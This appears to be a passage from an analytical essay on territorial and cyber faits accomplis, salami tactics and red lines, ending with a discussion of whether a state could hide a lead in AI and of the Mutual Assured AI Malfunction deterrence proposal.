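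Maass, in *Salami Tactics*, is less confident about troops who serve only as a signal. Such a tripwire works only if the government is willing to go to war after the attack, and it may not be willing to for a place of minor importance. He prefers forces that can slow an invader or deny it a quick victory. The challenger then has to decide whether to start a serious battle, rather than leaving that decision to the defender after a successful seizure. He thinks the battalions NATO decided in 2016 to send to Poland and the Baltic states are most useful if they strengthen local defences in this way.

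The Falklands and Crimea support part of Maass's argument. Argentina knew about the British marines on the Falklands and landed anyway, with enough men to make them surrender without killing any of them. A challenger that can capture a tripwire force may avoid much of the anger that killing its members would have caused. A garrison makes a seizure more dangerous only if the challenger believes it will fight. Ukraine had thousands of troops in Crimea, far more than a tripwire, but the interim government told them not to resist.

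Neither case shows that tripwires are useless, because their successes are hard to observe. If a challenger decides to leave a garrisoned island alone, no crisis occurs for historians to record. Challengers have increasingly chosen ungarrisoned places, which suggests that garrisons deter them. But governments also tend to station troops in places they would fight for anyway, so the value of the place, rather than the troops, may explain why challengers stay away. A fair test would compare places of similar value, some of which had garrisons for an unrelated reason, such as an old barracks or a good harbour.

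### Advancing without attacking

A defender can also try to prevent a seizure by drawing a red line, a warning that it will respond with force if the challenger does a particular thing. Altman uses the term "advancing without attacking" for the challenger's search for gaps in such lines. Red lines are most vulnerable where they leave a grey area, because the challenger can move into it without giving the defender a clear reason to shoot.

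The Berlin blockade is an example. After the Second World War, the United States, Britain and France occupied the western half of Berlin, which was deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. They had a written agreement with the Soviet Union about three air corridors to the city, but their use of the roads, railways and canals rested mostly on informal understandings. In June 1948, the Soviet Union closed those surface routes without attacking anyone, and left the air corridors open. The Western powers could have sent an armed convoy along the motorway, but they would probably have had to fire first.

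They flew supplies in instead. To stop the aircraft, the Soviet Union would have had to shoot them down in corridors it had agreed to in writing, and it chose not to. It lifted the blockade in May 1949. In this account, both sides spent the crisis looking for moves that would make the other choose between accepting a setback and firing the first shot.

A red line can also fail because the defender draws it too late or can't see whether anyone has crossed it. President John F. Kennedy warned publicly in September 1962 against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, but the Soviet operation was already under way and relied on secrecy. When the United States discovered the missiles, Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. The blockade also let him advance without attacking, since Soviet captains had to stop or risk a clash with the US Navy.

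Drawing clearer lines helps only partly. A government that lists exactly what it will fight for also tells the challenger what is probably safe to take. The government may prefer to stay vague, but that leaves the challenger more room to claim that it hasn't done anything forbidden.

### Slice by slice

A single small gain may matter little to either side, but a challenger can use salami tactics, a series of faits accomplis that are each too small to be worth a war and together add up to a large gain. Maass traces the name to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader, who claimed in the late 1940s to have cut off parts of a rival party like slices of salami. Schelling joked that a child must have invented the method. In his example, a child told not to go into the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little further, until his parents wonder what happened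 to the rule.

Maass uses a simple model to work out when a state would find a fait accompli attractive. The state decides whether to take something, and its rival then decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate. If the rival accepts, it loses what the state has taken and risks losing more later. If it retaliates, it suffers further harm and may not restore the earlier position. It should accept the loss when the harm from retaliating is greater than what it expects to save.

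Five conditions favour the challenger in this model: retaliation would hurt the rival, retaliation would probably not reverse the gain, the challenger can make the seizure with little effort or loss, the rival doesn't greatly fear further losses, and the challenger expects further gains. The last two are hard to meet together, because a challenger that wants more has to look satisfied to its rival. Maass notes that challengers therefore like to claim limited aims and a legal right to what they take, or to blame private citizens who supposedly acted on their own.

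His historical example is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. Spain was fighting Napoleon for its survival when James Madison became president in 1809, and rebellions were breaking out across its American empire. Madison sent an agent to West Florida to encourage a revolt. In September 1810, rebels captured the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge, and a month later Madison annexed the district. American forces took Mobile in 1813 without a fight.

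In East Florida, another of Madison's agents, George Mathews, gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians and seized the border town of Fernandina in 1812. Madison disowned him when Britain protested, but told the governor of Georgia not to force the rebels to hand the land back to Spain. In 1818, General Andrew Jackson invaded Florida to fight the Seminole and captured every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. President James Monroe said Jackson had exceeded his orders.

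Spain ceded Florida by treaty in 1819, but the earlier seizures had left it with little to negotiate about. John Quincy Adams, the US Secretary of State, warned the Spanish negotiator that if they didn't agree soon, Spain would no longer have Florida to give. A challenger can thus use seizures to make a later demand more persuasive. Adams also threatened to recognise the independence of Spain's rebellious colonies. In return for Florida, the United States took on up to $5 million of private claims against Spain and gave up its claim to Texas. In 1825 Adams, by then president, told his envoy in Mexico to ask for a border further into Texas.

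Maass's modern example is Russia, which fought a five-day war with Georgia in August 2008 and took control of two breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Against Georgia, this was closer to brute force than to a fait accompli, but Russia could still hope that the United States would accept it. President George W. Bush flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did little else. Russian forces later moved the border fences further into Georgia, sometimes at night.

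When Russia took Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions. By the end of 2015, Russia's prime minister estimated that these had cost the country more than $100 billion. Maass thinks Putin probably expected some punishment, though perhaps not so much, because he couldn't have known that the price of oil would also collapse. In the model, a state that expects retaliation may still seize something if it values the gain enough and the retaliation is unlikely to reverse it. Crimea gave Russia secure control of its naval base at Sevastopol and made it harder for Ukraine to join NATO.

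These cases illustrate the model well, but they don't test it. Maass chose both because they fitted its assumptions, and both challengers gained a lot of territory. Finding out how often salami tactics work would also require cases in which the rival stopped the challenger after one slice. Those are hard to identify, because a campaign that ended after one slice looks like an isolated seizure.

### When does the defender see a campaign?

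Salami tactics work best while the defender treats each loss separately. The earlier calculation of how much land a defender will let a challenger keep also ignored what the challenger might take next, and accounting for later seizures changes the result considerably.

Suppose again that the defender would lose 4 by fighting and thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning. It will then give up any single piece worth less than about 6.7. Now suppose a challenger wants land worth 10 in total and takes it in slices of 2. The defender would not fight for one slice by itself, since it could expect to recover only 1.2, less than the 4 it would lose. But if it is sure that the challenger wants everything, it should fight over the first slice, because it is then fighting for all 10 and can expect to save 6.

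The defender usually isn't sure whether the challenger will stop. Suppose the challenger will either stop after the present slice or go on to take everything, and that winning a war would recover the present slice and prevent further seizures.

| Slice the challenger has just taken | Land the defender could still lose | How sure of a campaign the defender must be before it fights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | More than 58 per cent |
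| Second | 6 | More than 78 per cent |
| Third | 4 | It never fights |

Each slice gives the defender more evidence of a campaign but leaves it with less to save. In this example, the defender has to conclude by the second slice that it faces a campaign, because by the third even certainty isn't enough to justify a war.

This changes if the defender could use the same war to recover the earlier slices. After the third slice, it would be fighting for the 6 it had already lost as well as the 4 it still held, and it should fight if it thought a campaign even 17 per cent likely. The challenger therefore has good reason to make each slice hard to retake before taking the next, by fortifying it or moving in settlers. Real slices also differ in value, and the defender may care much more about the last than the first, especially if the last includes its capital.

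Britain's response to Hitler's expansion in the 1930s shows a defender changing its mind. Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, annexed Austria in March 1938 and obtained the Sudetenland that autumn, through a mixture of seizures and threats. He could describe each step as uniting Germans or ending an unfair peace settlement, and many people in Britain thought he had a point. In March 1939, he occupied Prague and the rest of the Czech lands, where most people weren't German. He could no longer use the same justification, and within about two weeks Britain promised to defend Poland. By then, Germany had taken over Czechoslovakia's weapons factories and border defences, so Britain was in a worse position to oppose him than it would have been a year earlier.

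The Western response to Russia changed more gradually. The United States imposed no significant sanctions over Georgia in 2008, but it did over Crimea, and two years later NATO decided to send battalions to its eastern members. Maass points out that annexing Crimea so soon after the war in Georgia looked like part of a pattern that could threaten other countries in eastern Europe. He advises governments to work out in advance at what point a series of small losses would endanger something they consider vital.

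Recognising a campaign doesn't always help, though. Spanish leaders understood what the United States was doing in Florida and called it Machiavellian. They signed the treaty anyway, because a war might have cost them the rest of their American empire.

### Are invasions of whole countries faits accomplis?

American defence planners often use "fait accompli" for seizures far larger than a small piece of territory. In the scenarios they study most, Russia overruns Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, or China conquers Taiwan, before the United States can send enough forces to stop it. Kofman objects that these would be wars of conquest, because neither the Baltic states nor Taiwan would give up their independence without a fight.

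He thinks this confusion leads planners to prepare for the wrong thing. Most real faits accomplis involve small islands, empty mountains and poorly defined borders, and the challenger usually has an old claim to the place. Russia has no such claim to the Suwałki corridor, the strip of land along the Polish-Lithuanian border that it seizes in many war games. A small piece of land on the Estonian border or the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard would be more plausible targets, though he considers even these unlikely. China could use a fait accompli to take one of Taiwan's uninhabited islands, but not Taiwan itself.

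Kofman also argues that challengers base their decisions mainly on how much each side cares about the territory, and that planners give too much weight to the military balance. Onishi's cases only partly support this. Argentina thought Britain wouldn't fight for the Falklands, but it also thought Britain couldn't fight effectively so far from home, and most of the other challengers believed they could cope with a war if one came. Their estimates of the military balance were often wrong but still seem to have influenced them.

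Kofman's objection to the term is sound for Taiwan and the Baltic states themselves, but less decisive for the United States. A state can conquer one country by brute force while hoping that a more distant power will accept the result, as Iraq did with Kuwait in 1990. He replies that China's leaders would have to believe both that Taiwan would surrender quickly and that the United States would stay out, and that nobody has shown that they believe either. In the Baltic states, Russia would have to fight the NATO troops stationed there from the start, so it could hardly expect the alliance to stay out.

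Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, less than sixteen months after Kofman's article, supports his distinction. Russian forces advanced on Kyiv and Ukraine fought them from the first day, which had not happened in Crimea. But the invasion also shows the danger of planning only for the most common kind of seizure. Although attempts to conquer whole countries have been very rare since 1945, as he says, they do far more damage than the loss of an island. And a government that has gained land by small steps may still choose brute force if those steps don't get it what it wants.

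## Does the pattern hold for gains other than land?

Altman distinguishes gains that a challenger can take from gains that the other side has to give. Without anyone's agreement, a challenger can occupy an island, advance its nuclear programme, or send arms to rebels in a neighbouring country. Diplomatic recognition and an end to an adversary's support for rebels have to come from the other government.

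East Germany wanted both a gain it could take itself and one that only other states could grant. On the night of 12 August 1961 it began closing the border around West Berlin with barbed wire, to stop its citizens from leaving. The Western powers protested but left the barrier standing. East Germany also wanted those powers to recognise it as a state. Britain and France did so in 1973 and the United States in 1974, after West Germany had reached an agreement with East Germany. A state that can't take what it wants can bargain or pay for it instead of making threats.

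Such gains also depend on the other side continuing to cooperate. In the 1980s the United States sent arms through Pakistan to Afghans fighting the Soviet army. The Soviet Union couldn't end the supply on its own without sealing a long mountain border or attacking Pakistan. In the Geneva Accords of April 1988, Pakistan promised not to interfere in Afghanistan, but the arms kept coming.

A government can advance a nuclear programme by itself, although others may punish it for doing so. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, examine which weaknesses in a red line let a government make progress while limiting the punishment. A line might forbid enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and each would leave different activities permitted. In September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations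 and drew a red line across it to show how much medium-enriched uranium Israel would tolerate. Iran kept its stock below that amount and went on installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. This didn't protect the programme permanently, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites.

### Suez, 1956

On 26 July 1956, Nasser announced in a speech in Alexandria that Egypt was nationalising the Suez Canal Company, and Egyptian teams took over its offices while he was still speaking. Most of the shareholders were British or French, and the British government owned 44 per cent. The company had the right to run the canal until 1968. Jackson treats the takeover as a fait accompli carried out in a single decisive step rather than gradually.

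Nasser's position was unusually good. The canal was inside Egypt, so he didn't have to send troops across a border, and the last British soldiers had left their base beside it six weeks earlier. He offered to pay shareholders the latest market price. The next day, the British cabinet privately conceded that he had legally done little more than buy them out. If he had demanded the canal first, Britain and France would have had time to move the company's money abroad and perhaps to send troops back.

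Even so, Egypt could take only part of what made the canal valuable. The ships needed skilled pilots, most of them foreign, and Britain and France expected traffic to break down when these pilots left in September, but Egyptian pilots and new recruits kept the ships moving. Tolls were harder to secure because they depended on the shipowners, and many British and French owners kept paying into the old company's accounts in London and Paris. Egypt let their ships through anyway, since stopping them would have given Britain and France a reason to attack.

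They attacked anyway. Israel invaded Sinai on 29 October under a secret arrangement with Britain and France, which then joined the war. Jackson thinks Nasser probably hadn't meant to provoke an Israeli invasion. American financial pressure helped force the British and French out by the end of December. The nationalisation failed as an attempt to make a gain without a war, but Egypt kept the canal, partly because a powerful outsider wanted the fighting to stop.

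Such takeovers are usually less dangerous than Suez was. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America nationalised hundreds of foreign-owned companies, including most of the Middle East's oil industry, and very few of these takeovers led to war. In most cases, the mine or oilfield was already on the government's own soil, and the company's home country didn't think the shareholders' losses were worth fighting over.

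### The cyber fait accompli

Outside territory, scholars have developed the idea furthest for cyberspace. In the book *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that states gain there mainly by exploiting weaknesses in each other's networks, and seldom by making threats. Ward's (2023) review of the book, also titled *Cyber Persistence Theory*, quotes their view that cyber faits accomplis are states' primary behaviour in cyberspace, and that direct engagement, in which two sides contend over the same network, is secondary.

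Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett argue that the internet is hard to crash as a whole, and that a state would gain little by crashing it. But it contains billions of individual addresses, many of them poorly protected (summarised in Perkovich 2022, *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition*). Every state with an online economy is therefore always within reach of every capable rival. The three scholars conclude that a state that waits to be attacked will fall behind, so each has an incentive to keep looking for weaknesses in its own systems and its rivals'.

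Threats work less well under these conditions. Harknett (2023), in *How Strategy Must Align to Strategic Environments*, compares cyber threats with nuclear threats, which deter because nobody can doubt how much damage the weapons would do. A government facing a cyber threat can't predict the damage with nearly as much certainty, and may hope to prevent it. The state making the threat also faces Green and Long's dilemma, because revealing which weakness it plans to exploit would let the target fix it.

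In *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace*, Fischerkeller (2020) had already adapted Altman's definition. He keeps the condition that the target "chooses to relent rather than escalate in retaliation" but drops the requirement that the gain be quick, because many data thefts go on for months. In 2013 the security company Mandiant reported that Chinese operators stealing intellectual property had kept access to a victim's network for 356 days on average. He also avoids Altman's word "imposes" because it is too close to "imposing costs", a phrase from coercion theory.

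Another of his changes matters more for policy. Altman argues that challengers on land look for gaps in the defender's red lines. Fischerkeller thinks that in cyberspace they look for gaps in the technology, so clearer warnings would do little to stop them. His example is a single software flaw that became public in April 2017 and that attackers exploited for four quite different purposes within seven months. A government could hardly have drawn a red line against each use in advance.

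### How good is the evidence?

Fischerkeller's main examples are North Korea and China. By 2020, North Korea had stolen about $2 billion from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and used the money to improve its missiles and other weapons. He cites estimates that China's theft of commercial secrets was costing the American economy between $250 billion and $600 billion a year. Both countries made these gains without needing to persuade the United States to concede anything. North Korea's thefts have since grown. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in a single theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea.

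These examples show that a state can gain a great deal online without a threat, but the Chinese figures are weaker evidence than they look. They estimate American companies' losses, and a rival that copies a design may gain less than the owner loses if it lacks the skills to build the product. The range is also so wide that the true figure is very uncertain.

The broader claim that states conduct cyber operations mainly below the threshold of armed conflict is less controversial. *Cyberspace and Instability* (Chesney, Shires and Smeets, 2023) describes it as an academic consensus. According to the book's notes on contributors, Goldman led the team that wrote US Cyber Command's 2018 vision statement, which called for persistent action against rivals. The theory therefore supports a policy that one of its authors had helped to design. This is a good reason to look at data that other people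 collected, though it doesn't make the theory wrong.

The best-known data come from scholars who are more sceptical of that policy. Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, examined 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 11, or 4 per cent, seem to have produced even a temporary political concession, and in all 11 the state also used other means, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later version of the dataset, which runs to 2020 and has 433 incidents, 61 per cent of them espionage. The share with a concession fell from 4.5 to 2.8 per cent between versions because the researchers added 167 incidents but hardly any new concessions, leaving the total at about twelve.

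This 2.8 per cent isn't comparable with the 41 per cent of military threats that succeeded in Sechser's data, because Sechser counted only cases in which a state made an explicit demand. Most of the cyber incidents were attempts to steal information, which involve no demand, so the low figure doesn't show that coercion hardly ever works in cyberspace. To find the success rate of cyber threats, a researcher would have to count only the incidents in which a state demanded something.

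Valeriano and Jensen also found that 89 of their 272 operations drew a cyber response within a year. In some of the other 183, the target may have chosen to relent. In others, it may have answered with sanctions or criminal charges, or may not have known who was responsible.

They interpret the same record differently from Fischerkeller and his co-authors. They think states have used cyberspace for political warfare and coercive diplomacy, to signal to each other and relieve tension without using their armed forces. For example, after a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian bomber in November 2015, cyberattacks knocked out the websites of Turkish banks and ministries. They see the attacks as a Russian response that was safer than firing missiles. The attacks weren't a fait accompli in any useful sense, because Russia didn't gain anything it could keep.

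So the two camps disagree about what many operations are for, but agree that few of them win concessions. Criminal gangs do better, often locking up a company's data and getting paid to release it. This is coercion, so threats can evidently work in cyberspace when the victim can see the harm and can end it by paying. The technology alone therefore can't explain why states win so few concessions. They may want things from each other that are harder to concede than money, such as a change of policy.

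### Is a stolen file like a seized island?

The things states gain through cyber operations differ considerably in whether taking them keeps others from having them, as occupying an island does, and in what the loser can do in response. A spy who copies a file, for example, leaves the original where it was.

| Gain | Does the loser still have it? | What the loser can do to undo the gain |
|---|---|---|
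| An occupied island | No | Attack the troops on it |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | No | Trace and freeze it before the thief spends it |
| Copied personnel files | Yes, but they are no longer secret | Nothing |
| Access to a network | Yes | Repair the network and shut the intruder out |
| Sabotaged equipment | No | Build more |

Copied information is the hardest gain to reverse. In the earlier calculation, a defender's decision to fight depended partly on *q*, its chance of getting the land back. War can't make a rival forget a secret, so here *q* is zero. A defender that cared only about recovery would never fight over the secret, however valuable it was, though a defender might still retaliate to punish the thief or discourage the next theft. This supports Fischerkeller's point that cyber campaigns can add up to far more than a small piece of territory. The loser may also hold back because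 fighting would recover nothing, rather than because it would be dangerous, as it is for a state that has lost an island.

Access to a network is much easier to lose. Fischerkeller himself describes how the US National Security Agency found a serious flaw in Windows 10 and told Microsoft, which released a fix in January 2020. The fix closed off whatever gains other states might have made through the flaw. A country with an intruder in its network can repair its own computers, and doing so is unlikely to start a war. The intruder therefore lacks the main advantage of a state that has seized land, which is that the defender must start the violence to take it back. But the intruder keeps any information it has already copied.

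Some intruders want access they can use later. *Cyber Red Flags*, published by interface, points out that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American critical infrastructure, goes further than ordinary political spying. If China could use that access to disrupt power or water supplies in a crisis, the access would be more like a weapon than a piece of land, and it would last only until the United States found and removed it.

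Sabotage complicates Altman's distinction. The United States wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium, which seems to require Iran's consent. Around 2010, a cyber operation that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges. Perkovich mentions it as an example of a cyber fait accompli. The attackers could delay enrichment without Iran's consent, though they couldn't end it permanently. What a state can take without consent thus depends on its technology as well as on what it wants, and a new capability may let it do for itself part of what it would otherwise have to demand.

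### What if nobody notices?

Much cyber theft resembles pickpocketing more than the open grab in Altman's robbery example. The victim doesn't yet know the money is missing, so he hasn't decided to let it go.

Fischerkeller's 2020 definition seems to exclude such cases, since the target has to choose to relent. Harknett's definition includes them, because it also covers a target that is "unaware of the loss" or unable to respond. The wider definition describes more of what happens in cyberspace, but it drops the gamble that makes a fait accompli distinctive, which is that the victim will find out and do nothing. A state that relies on secrecy is betting that the victim won't find out, so its success is weak evidence that it could seize land openly.

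A theft that goes unnoticed at first can become a fait accompli when the victim discovers it and has to decide how to respond. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had copied the records of more than 20 million people from its Office of Personnel Management, including the background checks of officials with access to secrets. American officials blamed China. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said publicly that one had to salute the Chinese for it, and that his own agencies wouldn't have hesitated to do the same. The United States didn't impose sanctions over the theft.

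Fischerkeller uses this case as his example of a cyber fait accompli, and once discovered, it fits even the strict definition fairly well. But Clapper's remark suggests that the United States let the matter drop mainly because it regards spying on governments as normal. The interface paper likewise says that states may largely accept political espionage in peacetime. Governments don't regard the seizure of an island as normal, so a challenger can infer little about how they would respond to one from their tolerance of spying.

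Some scholars go further and doubt that most cyber activity is more than spying. In *Policy Roundtable*, a discussion of cyber conflict as an intelligence contest, Fischerkeller, Harknett and Michael Warner argue that states now steal on such a scale that it has become something other than spying. The other participants aren't convinced. If the sceptics are right, widespread online theft is weak evidence that states prefer taking to threatening. Governments have always stolen secrets and have hardly ever demanded them under threat, because a demand alerts the owner, who may hand over a convincing fake.

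The United States objected more strongly to theft from private companies. In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration let it be known that it was preparing sanctions against Chinese firms that had profited from stolen secrets. That September, shortly before the sanctions might have come, President Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would conduct or knowingly support such theft for commercial advantage. Washington couldn't end the theft by fait accompli, because only China could stop Chinese hackers for good, so it combined a threat with negotiation. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

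Fischerkeller and his co-authors want the United States to keep finding and closing weaknesses, and to disrupt hostile operations at their source, rather than depend on such promises. They also hope that years of this competition will establish legal limits on what states do online. Perkovich finds their diagnosis persuasive but is much less convinced by their remedy. He sees no good reason for Russia, North Korea or Iran to accept limits as the United States interprets them, since their cyber operations leave all three better off. Deterrence doesn't have a clearly better record. According to RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from August 2025, it is still unclear whether deterrent measures have made attacks on critical infrastructure rarer or less severe.

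### Why the territorial ratio doesn't carry over

No known dataset compares seizures with threats in cyberspace, where researchers have collected the most cases outside territory. Altman's ratio of land grabs to coerced cessions from 1918 to 2016 is therefore a finding only about land, and nobody can apply it to stolen data or nuclear programmes.

A wider comparison would need a list of threats made for non-territorial gains and a list of non-territorial gains that states took without consent. Sechser's list of military threats provides the first, with 87 episodes that involved no territorial demand, but the second is missing. The cyber dataset can't replace it, because it counts operations, including failures and harassment, rather than gains the attacker kept.

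Such a list would be hard to compile. Two researchers can usually agree on whether troops occupied an island, but one might count a year of theft from one company as a single gain and the other might count it as several hundred. They would also miss the most successful thefts, which the victims never discovered.

A single ratio of seizures to successful threats across all issues might not mean much anyway, because it would depend mostly on how many cases of each issue the researchers included. Diplomatic recognition by definition can't be seized, and states probably almost never obtain secrets by threat. It would be more informative to compare only gains that states can pursue either way, as they can with land. Foreign-owned mines and oilfields are a promising example, because a government can nationalise them outright or threaten to do so to get better terms from the owners.

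## Could a lead in AI be hidden, and why would a state hide it?

A state can use a secret capability to seize something, but if the capability stays secret, it can't deter the loser from trying to take back what was seized. An AI leader, meaning a state with much better access to advanced AI than its rivals, would face the same dilemma. Whether it should hide its lead depends partly on what rivals would do if they knew, and partly on whether the lead could go unnoticed.

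### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

Some writers think AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. They usually have in mind superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many of them also expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over improving AI and progress speeds up sharply. A country slightly ahead when this began could soon be far ahead.

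In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. In a ground war of 100 hours, Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and the coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a few months might be enough.

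*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly be a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival.

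### Would nuclear weapons still protect the others?

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubt that AI will give any state that kind of monopoly. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, they argue that even a poor country can resist pressure on anything it cares about enough if it can strike back after a nuclear attack. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but still have little success in making it do what they want.

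To remove that protection, a state leading in AI would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the communications that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to make retaliation hopeless. Submarines are especially hard to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and a navy can set out decoys that play recordings of a submarine. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. But a single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and the leading state could never rehearse the attack.

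Destroying every warhead in an arsenal is hard even with a high chance of destroying each one. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent each, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one survives. The real chances wouldn't be independent, since many warheads share a submarine and one good decoy could fool a whole network of sensors, but that also makes the attacker's estimate harder to trust.

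James Fearon, the political scientist behind the bargaining model of war, reaches a similar conclusion in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers published by RAND. He doesn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, to make it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state. Even if AGI made missile defences perfect, he points out, a nuclear power could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities.

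Aschenbrenner disagrees. He thinks better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large lead could let a state disarm a nuclear power without suffering devastating retaliation.

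Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. If progress is gradual, a threatened country can build decoys, move its launchers more often and protect its communications. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could outpace these countermeasures and create a dangerous period. They also expect the leading state to be slow to exploit it, because armed forces take time to test new technology and change their plans, and because a president might not believe an AI system's report that every Chinese warhead had been found.

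Winter-Levy describes a school of thought, long reflected in American policy, which holds that losing two cities to retaliation is very different from losing twenty. On this view, AI that let a state destroy most of a rival's weapons could make its threats against that rival more credible, even if it could not destroy them all.

The nuclear objection is persuasive against the idea that a lead in AI would automatically let one country rule the world. It is less reassuring for countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally willing to take risks for them. It is strongest where a country's survival or core territory is at stake, because a threat to start a nuclear war over something minor is hard to believe.

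### Why keep a lead secret?

Rivals of the state leading in AI might attack its AI projects before the lead became decisive. Fear of a decisive advantage would be enough to prompt an attack, whether or not AI could provide one. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

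Rivals might also catch up by copying. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without paying to train it. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their weights and their best research ideas. A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. A company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning, and can prevent most of it by not offering the model to outsiders.

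The third reason for secrecy is that rivals could fix the weaknesses that AI exploits. Green and Long's argument about clandestine capabilities applies directly to a software flaw that an AI system has discovered, but less well to a general lead. A country that learns its rival has much better AI researchers and ten times as many chips can't close that gap by patching its software. A state leading in AI could therefore reveal that its models are excellent at hacking but conceal which flaws they have found. Rivals would then know that they needed better security, but not where they needed it most.

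### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals would try to stop a state from gaining a strategic monopoly. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its project. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

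A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then covertly sabotage the project, for instance by bribing an employee to tamper with the training data or by making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and eventually with missiles. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

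They argue that this situation already exists because AI projects are easy to damage. No country can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. Covert sabotage could also be hard to detect, because training a large model is unpredictable and engineers might blame a disappointing result on bad luck.

MAIM works only if rivals find out about a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and his co-authors think spies could use one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service, to detect such projects at most AI companies. They also want states to agree on inspections and make clear what would lead to an attack. A state that could hide its project would escape the threat of attack, so the more seriously it took that threat, the more reason it would have to hide the project.

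In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability | Why it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% | Many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence |
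| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up anyway |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or continue in better-protected data centres |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since it rests on one researcher's judgements, but the exercise shows that several things all have to go right for MAIM to stop a race.

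Delaney also points out that no obvious line separates an acceptable AI project from a dangerous one. The United States could use salami tactics, adding chips and enlarging its training runs so gradually that no single step seemed worth an attack. It wouldn't need to hide anything as long as each change looked small. He counters that vague red lines can still deter, because a state that doesn't know where the line is may stay well away from it.

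Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that future projects might use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix their own software flaws, and might be much better at catching human saboteurs. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects all threats of preventive attack in favor of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

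### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the probability of a preventive war over AGI is low. They examine three scenarios for the political conditions that make such wars more likely, and find that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

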